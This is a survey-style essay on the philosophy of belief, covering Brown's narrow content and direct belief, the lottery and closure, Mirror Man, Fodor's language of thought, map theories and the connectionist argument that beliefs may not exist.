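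A description that does qualify is hard to find, and Brown leaves the problem unsolved. "The longest line I see" fails because a well-known illusion with arrowheads can make the shorter of two lines look longer. "The line that looks longest to me" seems to mean the line I believe is longest, so it already presupposes a belief about that particular line. "The thing producing these sensations" could pick out any of their many causes, and if the thinker were a brain in a vat, it might pick out a mad scientist.

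Brown uses the competent-use clause to explain Art's case. In both situations Art takes "I have arthritis in my thigh" to be true. In one, the sentence expresses the proposition that he has arthritis in his thigh, and in the other it expresses the proposition about the broader ailment. In each situation, Art believes the proposition the sentence expresses there. He doesn't need to understand the word "arthritis" fully, as long as he can use the sentence to assert what it expresses in his community. Brown agrees with Burge that Art's belief is about a disease rather than a sentence, but thinks Art has it only because he has another belief that is about a sentence. Brown doesn't extend this to every belief, since Art probably believes he is hungry without the help of any words. The clause matters more for language models, because they deal with the world mostly through sentences.

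### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

Suppose a woman knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Brown thinks that in at least some contexts people in her position do believe that a particular ticket, such as ticket 1, will lose. He can imagine saying sincerely that he believes his ticket will lose but bought it in case he was wrong. The woman's belief that ticket 1 will lose can't be a direct belief, though, because ticket 1 wins in some of the worlds that suit her best.

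If each ticket wins in an equal share of the worlds, "ticket 1 loses" is true in 99.9 per cent of them, and so is the corresponding sentence about any other ticket. "Every ticket loses" is true in none. By the large-majority clause, if n is 95, she believes of each ticket that it will lose, but doesn't believe that they all will.

For values of n in between, the clause gives odder results. "Tickets 1 to k all lose" is true in (1,000 − k)/1,000 of the worlds. With n at 95, she believes that the first 49 tickets will all lose (95.1 per cent), but not that the first 50 will (exactly 95 per cent). Brown presumes that n varies with context, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary.

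A more serious question is what a percentage of worlds means if there are infinitely many of them. Brown points out that half the positive integers are even, although there are just as many even ones as integers. But that proportion depends on the order in which we take the integers. It is half in their usual order, but if we listed two odd numbers before each even one, about a third of the numbers in any long stretch of the list would be even. The clause therefore needs some way of measuring sets of worlds, which Brown doesn't provide.

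The lottery also shows that ordinary belief isn't closed under logical consequence, meaning that people don't believe everything that follows from what they believe. The woman believes of each ticket that it will lose, and she believes that these are all the tickets. It follows that no ticket will win, but she doesn't believe that. Kripke's original Pierre doesn't believe that some city is both pretty and not pretty, though this follows from two things he does believe. If belief were closed, there would be no point in trying to convince someone of a conclusion by showing that it follows from their own views.

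On Brown's account, direct belief is closed under implication and conjunction. Let B be the set of worlds that suit someone best. She directly believes P if P is true throughout B, that is, if B ⊆ P. If P implies Q, then P ⊆ Q, so B ⊆ Q, and she directly believes Q too. If B lies inside both P and Q, it lies inside their overlap, so she directly believes "P and Q". Brown is therefore inclined to be a holist about direct belief, holding that there is fundamentally one big direct belief, B, and that the smaller ones are whatever follows from it. By contrast, he calls the total object of belief a "grab-bag". People believe the things in it through different clauses and because of different features of themselves and their surroundings, so those things needn't fit together.

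Logic seems to provide a counterexample to closure. Someone could directly believe that certain axioms are true and that a certain rule of inference is correct. It follows that every theorem is true, yet nobody believes this of every theorem. Brown tentatively answers that directly believing a rule is correct would require directly believing all its instances. Most people who accept a rule are only disposed to follow it, or believe that a sentence stating it is true. This answer saves closure, but it means that much of what we ordinarily call knowing some logic is not direct belief. The argument for closure also relies on treating propositions as sets of possible situations. If propositions have sentence-like structure, Q can be true throughout B without the person believing it.

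### Does Art really believe it?

Kent Bach denies that Art believes he has arthritis in his thigh. In Bach's view, the concept Art associates with the word "arthritis" isn't the concept of arthritis, so Art's accepting the sentence is no evidence that he has a belief about arthritis. Burge had said that Art has the right concept but understands it incompletely, and Bach finds the idea of an incompletely understood concept mysterious. Gabriel Segal similarly holds that Art believes something that is hard to put into English, because English has no word for exactly the cases Art would count as arthritis.

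Brown replies that the case doesn't depend on any theory of concepts. Most people who hear it say that Art believes he has arthritis in his thigh, and Bach concedes that Art, once corrected by a doctor, would still say he had believed it. The ordinary notion of a concept has too little content to overturn that judgment. It even allows that Art has the belief without the concept, just as we might say that Fido believes his bone is in the back yard without crediting him with the concept of a bone. Brown adds that Burge's examples cover so many words that Bach would have to reject much of what we ordinarily say about people's beliefs. As a compromise, he suggests to Bach that Art doesn't directly believe he has arthritis in his thigh.

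Brown seems to have the better of this exchange, but his main distinction would stand even if he lost it. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020), in *Précis of narrow content*, give a case in which nobody misuses a word. Juhani is hungry and believes that Juhani is hungry. His exact duplicate in a far-off land doesn't believe that Juhani is hungry, and has presumably never heard of Juhani. This case is enough to refute essential characterization. Bach could still dispute how much of what we believe is indirect.

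Brown admits that the competent-use clause has its own problem. Being able to use a sentence competently presumably involves believing that it expresses a certain proposition. That belief will usually be indirect too, and Brown doubts that his four clauses can explain where it comes from. He says there are surely other conditions under which people believe things, and calls the account an incomplete sketch.

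### Can a content be purely internal?

The first step of Brown's theory requires some narrow contents, which are contents that depend only on the believer's intrinsic properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, which Brown also wrote, sets out an argument by Jerry Fodor that such contents must exist. Fodor argues that people act as they do because of the contents of their beliefs and desires, and that a thing's power to cause effects must be intrinsic to it. Since ordinary contents aren't intrinsic, as Art's case shows, he concludes that the contents that cause people's actions must be narrow.

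Burge rejected the premise about causal powers. A heart and an organ that pumps waste might be so alike that a surgeon could replace one with the other, but it would still be reasonable to classify them differently by what they do in their normal surroundings. The example shows that a science can sort things by their relations to other things, though what the two organs share is still useful, since the surgeon would rely on it.

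Stalnaker has a more basic doubt, reported in the 2002 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*. In reply to the argument from Pierre's rationality, he agrees that we have to distinguish the world according to Pierre from the proposition that London is pretty. But he doesn't think the world according to Pierre is purely internal, because he thinks belief states are as "causally and socially infected" as the language we use to describe them.

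Art's supposedly direct belief that he has the disease called "arthritis" in his thigh illustrates the difficulty. The sentence we use to report it contains the word "disease", and we could imagine a community that uses that word differently too. Brown later grants the point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone might believe that the colourless, odourless liquid called "water" is wet, while an exact duplicate lives among people who use "liquid" for very finely granulated solids. Replacing "liquid" with a longer description only adds more words that a community could use differently.

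Brown suggests there that narrowness may come in degrees. One content is narrower than another if we have to imagine a more remote situation to find a duplicate who lacks it. The idea could be useful even if no content is perfectly narrow, just as flatness is a useful idea though nothing is perfectly flat. The suggestion is sensible, but it weakens the 1992 theory. That theory derived indirect beliefs from direct ones, and if nobody has any direct beliefs in the strict sense, it can only explain broader beliefs by somewhat narrower ones. One could instead call a belief direct if the person would have it throughout some limited range of situations, but then what counts as direct would depend on the range.

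Defining what a person believes by the worlds that suit her best has problems beyond the one about fur and snow. A woman who believes that a homicidal maniac is after her would do much better in a world without one, so the worlds that suit her best are not worlds where her belief is true. Stalnaker takes Dennett to mean the worlds she is best prepared to cope with. That reading has a problem too, because martial arts training prepares people for attackers they don't believe exist.

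Fodor and Stephen White proposed a different kind of narrow content that avoids these troubles. They identified it with the function that gives the ordinary content for each situation, much like a row of the table in Brown's definition. Duplicates have the same function, so the content is narrow. But this content isn't true or false until we specify a situation, and we can't state it in English, because English sentences have ordinary contents. Fodor called this in a sense a "no content" account of narrow content, and he later gave up the idea that narrow content matters to psychology.

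Stich and Valerie Walker tried to express narrow contents in a bracket notation. Having the narrow content [water is wet] means being in a state that either has the ordinary content that water is wet or is a physical copy of one that does. This gives the same narrow content to everyone who believes that water is wet, including a chemist and someone who has never heard of hydrogen. In *Belief states and narrow content*, Brown (1993) sets a requirement that the notation doesn't meet. If narrow content is to help explain what people do and infer, physical copies must share it, but people who believe the same thing must also be able to differ in it. Pierre, for example, is related to the proposition that London is pretty in two very different ways. The requirement rules out some accounts of narrow content but doesn't show that any account succeeds.

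### Mirror Man

The most sustained attack on narrow content is Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's 2018 book *Narrow Content*. They grant that narrow contents exist, since assigning every thought the same content would trivially give duplicates the same contents. They ask instead whether any narrow content is theoretically useful. They start with the modest condition that a thought's content and its circumstances should together determine whether it is true.

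Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices in the same world, each thinking "I am in room 250", and only one of them is right. If their thoughts have the same content, that content must be true or false of a person as well as a world. Many defenders of narrow content accept this, and Brown says in a note that a belief state is best characterised by a property, which could be the property of being in room 250. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne also describe Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats endlessly. Her same thought can be true on one occasion and false on another, so its content must be true or false of a time as well.

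Their main example is Mirror Man, whose left half is a perfect mirror image of his right. On one side he sees the philosopher Kit Fine and thinks "that is human". On the other he sees a perfect wax copy of Fine and has a matching thought, which is false. The two thoughts are exactly alike from the inside, so they would have to share any narrow content. They also belong to the same person in the same world at the same time, so none of these can account for the difference in truth. One way out is to let a content be true or false relative to the individual thought as well. But then all thoughts could have the same content, with every difference in truth attributed to which thought it is, and content would explain nothing.

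Some critics deny that the Mirror Man case is possible as described. David Chalmers suggests that mirror-image thoughts aren't exact duplicates, and Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that Mirror Man's two hemispheres are in effect two agents. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne give further examples that are meant to answer both objections. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that it doesn't refute internalism on any of them. In *The nature of content*, Sawyer (2020) objects that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne treat indexical thoughts such as "that is human" like all other thoughts, which makes many of their arguments irrelevant to whether thought content is narrow.

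*Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content* (Jerzak 2020) questions how much would follow even if the argument worked. Suppose oranges and lemons differed only in whether one of their molecules was left-handed or right-handed. If mirror images count as duplicates, an orange could be a perfect duplicate of a lemon, and being a lemon would depend on something outside the fruit. This is very different from the kind of dependence on surroundings that Burge had in mind.

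Jerzak's other objection bears more directly on Brown. The argument assumes that we can pick out a particular thought in Mirror Man's left half and ask what its content is. Stalnaker doubted that we can identify "something that is the belief or intention in abstraction from its content". Someone who shares that doubt will assign contents to the whole person instead. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also prefers to ask about whole people, but thinks that this strengthens the case against narrow content. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021), in *Reply to Byrne*, maintain that assigning contents to thoughts better suits the usual aims of narrow content's defenders, but they concede that on one way of assigning contents to whole people, Mirror Man would pose no threat to narrow content.

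Brown assigns direct beliefs to whole people, so the argument as stated doesn't apply to his view. Mirror Man is still a problem for the acquaintance clause. To believe of Fine that he is human, Mirror Man needs a description based purely on acquaintance that fits Fine but not the wax copy. "The one on my left" would work, but if he can think of Fine in that way, his two thoughts aren't alike. Without such a description, the clause implies that he has no belief about either of them, although he clearly seems to have one about each.

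Another problem with assigning contents only to whole people is that an explanation of what someone did can depend on a single belief. Sydney, for example, went to the fridge because she thought there was a beer in it. Brown's method may yield her total narrow content, but he concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it isn't clear whether or how it could be applied to a more specific state, such as her belief about the beer.

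## The view that belief requires a structured inner representation

Brown's method couldn't clearly single out Sydney's belief about the beer from everything else she believes. A theory on which each belief is a separate item in her head avoids this problem, and Jerry Fodor developed the best-known theory of this kind. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he proposed that people think in an inner code, often called Mentalese, with its own vocabulary and grammar. In his theory, Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge because her brain stores a Mentalese sentence with that meaning and uses it in the way that makes it a belief. If she merely hoped there was beer, her brain would use the same sentence differently.

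Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, quotes Fodor's definition of having a propositional attitude as "being in some computational relation to an internal representation". The relation consists in what the brain's processes do with the representation, which is a sentence in the brain. It is computational because those processes respond to the sentence's form, much as a calculator's circuits respond to patterns of digits. Klempner, who rejects the theory, says it implies that a scientist with the right scanner and enough psychology could point to a bit of someone's brain and truthfully say "That's his belief that snow is white."

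### What a sentence in the head would have to do

Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, explains the idea by imagining a tiny television screen inside his head, covered in English sentences. If they were the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, they would have nothing to do with his beliefs. They could instead match what he believes, so that "there is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant comes into view and vanishes when it leaves. But the sentences would still be only a record of his beliefs if a surgeon could remove the screen without changing his thought or behaviour.

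So Stich adds a device that scans the screen. When it finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", it adds "Sven loves pasta". If someone covers up "Sven is an Italian", "Sven loves pasta" never appears. If the sentences also help produce decisions in the right way, Stich thinks we could safely say that believing is a relation between a person and a sentence inside them.

A cassette of an audiobook contains sentences, although nobody can see them by looking at the tape. A brain could contain sentences in a similar sense if some code matched words to types of neural state, and matched relations between words, such as "is the next word after", to relations between those states. Stich doubts that there is a fully general answer to when a brain state counts as encoding a sentence.

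The hypothesis would explain two familiar facts about belief. First, even if Bart is the president of Yale, David can believe that Bart is a spy without believing that the president of Yale is a spy. On Fodor's view, the two beliefs would be different inner sentences, and David has only one of them. Second, beliefs and desires combine in regular patterns. If Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes he needs a visa, he will typically want a visa. The same pattern holds for any goal A and any necessary step B, which is easy to understand if the brain's processes respond to the form of what it stores.

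### Thoughts made of parts

Fodor also argued from the number of different thoughts people can have. Someone who knows 100 names and 20 verbs such as "loves" can form 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 sentences of the form "John loves Mary". Putting "Ann believes that" in front, with any of the 100 names in place of "Ann", gives 20 million more, and the speaker can repeat this step without limit. A finite brain couldn't hold a ready-made state for each of an unlimited number of thoughts, but it could build them from a finite set of parts.

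A critic can reply that the unlimited capacity is an idealisation, since people have only finitely many thoughts before they die. According to Klempner, Fodor therefore preferred to rely on what he called systematicity: people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book might be able to ask for the station and nothing else, but nobody knows their native language that way. Fodor explained this by saying that sentences have parts which speakers can recombine. He concluded that the same must be true of thoughts, but admitted that he did so "for want of an alternative account".

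Maps are an alternative to sentences for some thoughts. A map that can show a church north of an inn can also show the inn north of the church if the two symbols are swapped. Systematicity therefore supports representations with parts that can recombine, but it doesn't establish that these representations are sentences. *Beliefs and sentences in the head* (*Synthese*, 1989) defends the stronger conclusion that they are. It argues that we can identify what someone believes only by matching the causal relations among their belief states to inferences in ordinary language, and that only things with a syntax can stand in inferential relations. A defender of maps would dispute the second premise, since someone can infer from a map that the inn is south of the church.

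### Which belief caused the act?

Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is at the office. She goes to the office. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, point out that on our ordinary view of the mind, either pair of attitudes, or both, could have caused her trip. She may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though wanting to send e-mail could have been enough to make her go on another day.

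They describe a similar case involving inference. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. He may have known about the hotel for months and still have reached his conclusion by thinking only about the train.

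If the two beliefs are two stored sentences, Clouseau used the one his brain retrieved. If he had only one undivided state, it is much less clear what using one belief and not the other would amount to. Asking what he would have done without the belief about the train doesn't show which one he used, because he might then have used the one about the hotel. Someone who rejects stored sentences could point to the thoughts that passed through Clouseau's mind at the time. This would help when he reasoned consciously, but people draw many conclusions without noticing how.

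I find this the most persuasive of Fodor's considerations, because it concerns what individual beliefs do, not just what a person can think. But it assumes there is usually a definite answer about which belief was the cause.

### Cards, dollars and hidden numbers

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Against dispositionalism* that experiments in psychology also favour structured representations. In one experiment from the 1950s, Jerome Bruner and colleagues asked people to sort a deck of cards. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. With an ordinary deck, the two instructions call for the same pile. If "non-diamonds and non-hearts" contains two negations in the mind as well as in English, the second group has an extra step, because after recognising a card as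 a spade they must work out that it is neither of the excluded suits.

A dispositionalist, who takes belief to be a pattern of dispositions, could say that believing the second instruction simply includes being disposed to sort slowly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reasonably ask where that disposition comes from. But the experiment used instructions that people had just heard in words, so it doesn't show that a belief someone has held for years, such as that lakes are cold, has a sentence-like form.

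In 1959, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith ran an experiment that bears on how beliefs change. Their subjects did a tedious task, turning knobs 90 degrees at a time. The experimenters then asked them to tell the next person that it had been fun, and paid them either $1 or $20 for the lie. Afterwards, those paid $1 reported liking the task more than those paid $20. If rewards simply made people like whatever they were paired with, the $20 group should have liked the task more.

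The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 was not. The people paid $1 believed that they were decent and that they had lied for almost nothing. This conflict was unpleasant, and they resolved it by coming to believe that the task hadn't been so dull. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum infer that beliefs are real inner states with their own laws, which neither common sense nor a list of dispositions would have predicted.

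The law itself is less secure than it once looked. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a replication, run in 39 laboratories, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who were free to refuse changed their opinions no more than students given little choice, contrary to what the theory predicts. Even if the original explanation is right, it requires only that beliefs be able to conflict and cause discomfort, which they could do without being sentences.

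A third experiment comes closer to testing for structure. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. They responded more quickly to 8 afterwards, but flashing an 8 didn't make them quicker with 3. One would expect this if the mind automatically applies the rule that takes "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". One might expect a plain association between the two numbers to work in both directions, although it could also be stronger in the order people had read them.

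### How many beliefs does the brain store?

Fodor's theory fits well with particularism, the view that each thing a person believes has its own partial belief state. Holists hold that a person believes each thing only through their total belief state, which doesn't divide into one part per belief. Particularism is hard to maintain if every part has to be a stored sentence, because people have endlessly many tacit beliefs, such as Dennett's example that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats.

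Most defenders of inner sentences therefore take a middle view. The brain stores a limited set of core beliefs explicitly, and the person believes the rest implicitly, because they would form the right inner sentence if the question came up. Sydney's belief about the beer may be a core belief, while her belief that the fridge contains fewer than 4,652 beers is implicit. The drawback is that the theory itself then relies on dispositions to explain implicit beliefs, though these are dispositions to form representations.

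Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are stricter, and hold that a person literally believes only what their brain stores. They think we can identify those beliefs by experiment. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets, but has never considered whether there are fewer than 127, should generally take longer to agree to the second claim, because they have to infer it. But response times alone can't show whether a belief is stored, since retrieving an old password may take longer than working out for the first time that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

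Another worry is that a brain either contains a sentence or doesn't, while people are more confident of some things than of others. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) discuss this as an objection to the "belief box", the usual metaphor for the place where inner sentences count as beliefs. Part of the answer is that stored information can be more or less accessible. A man who is slowly forgetting a colleague's name may fail to recall it but recognise it when he hears it. Accessibility explains some cases in which it is unclear whether a person believes something, but it doesn't explain confidence, since someone may recall instantly that they think a horse has a 60 per cent chance of winning. To explain confidence, the theory would need something more, such as a number attached to each sentence.

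### The program that wanted its queen out

Dennett raised a different problem in "A Cure for the Common Code?", an essay on Fodor's book that he reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). He had heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could plan to chase the queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency resulted from everything else the program did. Dennett saw no reason to expect people's beliefs to correspond more directly to items in their brains.

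Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing the rules a system follows from the information it applies them to. The program has to represent the positions on the board explicitly, because it computes by operating on those representations, but it needn't represent its rules. If it never consults the rule "get the queen out early" as a step in choosing a move, no thought with that content occurs in it, and Fodor's theory doesn't require it to contain a sentence expressing that rule. Some rules have to work without being written down, because a system that had to look up a further rule each time it applied one could never begin.

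Fodor's reply is consistent, but it leaves out part of what ordinary talk about belief seemed to cover. The designer's remark explained and predicted the program's play, as attributions of belief are supposed to do. Fodor has to say that it described either no belief or a belief that caused nothing on its own. He faces the same choice about a driver who always leaves more room behind lorries than behind cars, if she has never thought about it and no stored sentence guides her.

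### Inner states without inner sentences

A philosopher can accept that beliefs are inner states but deny that they have the structure of sentences. Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, describes belief states without referring to words or grammar. He starts from the idea that a state of an organism carries the information that P if the fact that P caused it and the organism wouldn't have been in it otherwise. Because beliefs can be false, he says that a state represents that P if it would carry that information under normal conditions. To be a belief state, it must also be available to guide what the organism does to get what it needs.

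Stalnaker gives the example of Angus, who believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. Angus says so when asked, and he chose Liverpool when he wanted the shorter trip from Edinburgh to one of the two cities. Suppose he stores his geography in a mental map and consults it to answer such questions. Then nothing in his head has the structure of the sentence "Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London", yet it would be absurd to tell him that he doesn't believe it. Stalnaker accepts that people may store some information in sentences, but he argues that when we say what someone believes, we aren't making a claim about how they store it.

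A person can even learn something from a sentence without storing it as a sentence. In an example Stalnaker takes from Dennett, someone who has never heard of Berdichev learns that Balzac was married there. The new belief depends on the English sentence that conveyed it, but the listener might store it only as an addition to a mental map.

Mathematical beliefs are the hard cases for Stalnaker because sets of possible situations don't distinguish one mathematical truth from another. He imagines a community that counts in base eight, where "twenty-six" stands for the number we call twenty-two and "one hundred" for sixty-four. A child there says that twenty-six times one hundred is twenty-six hundred. This is the same arithmetic as our 22 × 64 = 1,408, but the child has only added two zeros, so it seems wrong to say that the child believes that 22 × 64 = 1,408. Stalnaker takes the example to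 support his view that mathematical beliefs are partly about notation. A defender of inner sentences would say instead that the child stores a simple sentence and lacks a more complicated one.

David Lewis took the comparison with maps further in the 1990s, as did David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson in their textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996). Lewis called "beliefs" a bogus plural, and compared having beliefs to having the blues or the mumps. On this view, a person has one large representation of how things are, and we can read particular beliefs off it.

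A map with ten towns settles 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 distances between pairs of towns, and so 45 × 44 ÷ 2 = 990 comparisons between two distances, such as Angus's. No part of the map is devoted to any one comparison. Moving the mark for Liverpool can change its distance from all nine other towns, and those nine distances figure in 360 of the comparisons. One small correction therefore bears on hundreds of beliefs, which don't have to be found and revised one by one.

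A well-chosen list of sentences can have a similar advantage. Ten sentences giving each town's coordinates would settle the same 990 comparisons, and changing one of them would have the same effects. A person would have to calculate each comparison from the coordinates, but could see it on a map just by looking. A brain can't look at its own map, so some process has to extract the answer in either case. Maps contrast most with a theory on which each of the 990 comparisons is a separate item, and defenders of core beliefs don't hold that theory.

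Maps are also poor at representing some of what people believe. It is hard to see how a map without words could show that the inn is either north or south of the river, or that no town has two cathedrals. A single ordinary map also can't contradict itself. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No single map could show all three. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments, which guided him on different occasions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also accept fragments, but think that only stored representations explain what is fragmented.

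### A network that learned sixteen facts

Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew a more radical conclusion from the idea that information needn't divide into one item per belief. They argued that everyday psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs are separable states that have meanings and help cause other attitudes and behaviour. For example, someone may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

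Older computer models of memory fitted this assumption well. In the semantic networks of Allan Collins and Ross Quillian, each proposition had its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involved. A researcher could delete one proposition without changing the others, or check whether a particular search had reached "cats have paws".

Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, which they called Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They coded each sentence as a string of 16 digits. The first eight stood for the animal (11000011 for dogs and 11001100 for cats) and the last eight for what it was said to have (00001111 for fur). They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network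 also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't among the training sentences.

If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 64 weights between the input and hidden units, 4 between the hidden units and the output, and 5 biases, which are numbers added in at the hidden and output units. These 73 numbers store everything the network learned. Many of them contribute to each answer, and each affects its answers for many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its representation of "Dogs have fur" on some occasion, since no particular part of the network is that representation.

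They then trained Network B on the same sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and the differences didn't form a distinct part that stored the extra fact. The two networks, and indefinitely many others, all store the information that dogs have fur. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, they share no feature of their units and weights that would make them a natural group. Everyday psychology, however, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports general laws.

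The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Networks of this kind usually start from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would probably also differ in many places. Continuing to train Network A on the seventeenth sentence would have been a better test of what adding one fact does.

Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if networks like theirs give the best account of human memory, and do so as theories of the mind itself rather than of how the brain implements some more familiar kind of memory, then there are no beliefs. They did not argue that memory does work this way. They noted that a critic who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same conditional to argue against such networks.

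### Are the parts there after all?

One early suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity the network produces when it receives that sentence. In Network A, that pattern is the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in the four hidden units. But a pattern of activity lasts only as long as the input, and people can believe that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested identifying the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions can't be separated from one another. Clouseau's belief about the train must be able to have an effect while his belief about the hotel has none, and they saw no way for one disposition in such a network to have an effect without the others.

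Alternatively, the network may store its facts separately, but in a way that nobody can see by inspecting individual weights. A word processor may scatter one sentence across many places in a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding something similar in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that this was likely.

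A much simpler network shows how this could happen. Suppose a single unit has two weights, and answers "true" if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and "false" if it is negative. Code "Dogs have fur" as (1, 1) and "Cats have gills" as (1, −1). Train the unit by adding the code for each true sentence to its weights and subtracting the code for each false one:

(1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2).

For "Dogs have fur" the sum is 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2, so the answer is "true". For "Cats have gills" it is 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −2, so the answer is "false". Neither weight is specific to one fact, but we can still remove the first fact and leave the second intact by subtracting (1, 1) from the weights. With the new weights, (−1, 1), the unit gives 0 for "Dogs have fur", which is no answer, and still gives −2 for "Cats have gills".

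We can also work out which fact was responsible for an answer. When the unit received "Dogs have fur", the part of the weights that came from that sentence contributed 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The part that came from "Cats have gills" contributed (−1) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0. So the first fact was active and the second idle, as in Clouseau's case, although both were stored across the same two weights.

The facts in this example separate cleanly because the network has no hidden units and the two codes don't overlap, in the sense that multiplying them digit by digit and adding the results gives zero. The codes in Network A do overlap, so its facts may not separate as cleanly. Paul Smolensky, whose account of neural networks Ramsey and colleagues had relied on, argued in the 1990s that networks like theirs do have features in common at this more abstract level of description. Researchers have to find out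 whether a given network stores facts separably, and they have since tried to do so with much larger networks, including language models.

Some critics deny that the existence of beliefs depends on the answer. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which basic physics doesn't mention but gives no reason to doubt. Bogdan (2015) argues that everyday talk of belief is a practice for sharing and using information about one another, and doesn't imply any particular design for the mind. Ramsey and colleagues recognized that a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. They argued that if networks like theirs proved to be the right account of memory, beliefs would be more like phlogiston, which doesn't exist, than like the planets, but they acknowledged that there is no precise way to tell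 the two kinds of case apart.

A more modest form of eliminativism holds that science may divide belief into several more precise categories and stop using the general one. Moore (2021) replies in *Belief and Cognitive Science* that nobody has yet fully worked out those categories, and that the general concept is still useful in research on how infants understand other people.

Angus's case also raises a difficulty for the argument from networks. He seems to believe that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, but his mental map has no separate part for that belief and so, like a network, lacks propositional modularity. If he does believe it, a believer needn't have one inner part per belief. Someone who answers the argument this way still has to explain how Clouseau could have used what he knew about the train and not what he knew about the hotel. A map theorist might say that Clouseau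 consulted one region of his map and not another, but that would bring back separable parts, though larger ones than single sentences.

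## The view that belief is a pattern and not an inner item

We would credit Angus with his belief about Edinburgh based on what he says and which trips he chooses, whether he had stored a map, a list of sentences or the weights of a network. Some philosophers conclude that believing consists in what someone does, thinks and would do, and that how a brain stores information matters only because something has to produce this pattern.

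Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the classic source of the idea. In a passage quoted in Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Ryle lists only what someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tends to do, think and feel. She readily tells herself and others that it is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. She is also prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters.

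### Narrow and wide dispositions

Early dispositional theories defined believing that P as being disposed to certain outward behaviour, such as agreeing when someone says that P or acting as though P were true. Roderick Chisholm objected in 1957 that no such behaviour follows from a belief alone. Geronimo may believe that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes, but he is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and has roughly the right idea of how to get there. A definition that includes these conditions uses the notions of belief and desire, which the theory was supposed to replace with talk of behaviour.

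One response is to define belief and desire together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Stalnaker's 1984 version, in which someone believes that P if what she is disposed to do would generally get her what she wants in a world where P and her other beliefs were true. She desires that P if what she is disposed to do would generally make P true in a world where her beliefs were true. Sydney's walk to the fridge fits a desire for beer and a belief that the fridge contains beer. It fits a desire for cheese and a belief that the fridge contains cheese equally well, so the theory has to consider everything she is disposed to do.

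Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this kind of theory narrow dispositionalism. A narrow theory can include cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to draw a conclusion, as well as behavioural ones. It leaves out phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, while a wide theory includes them.

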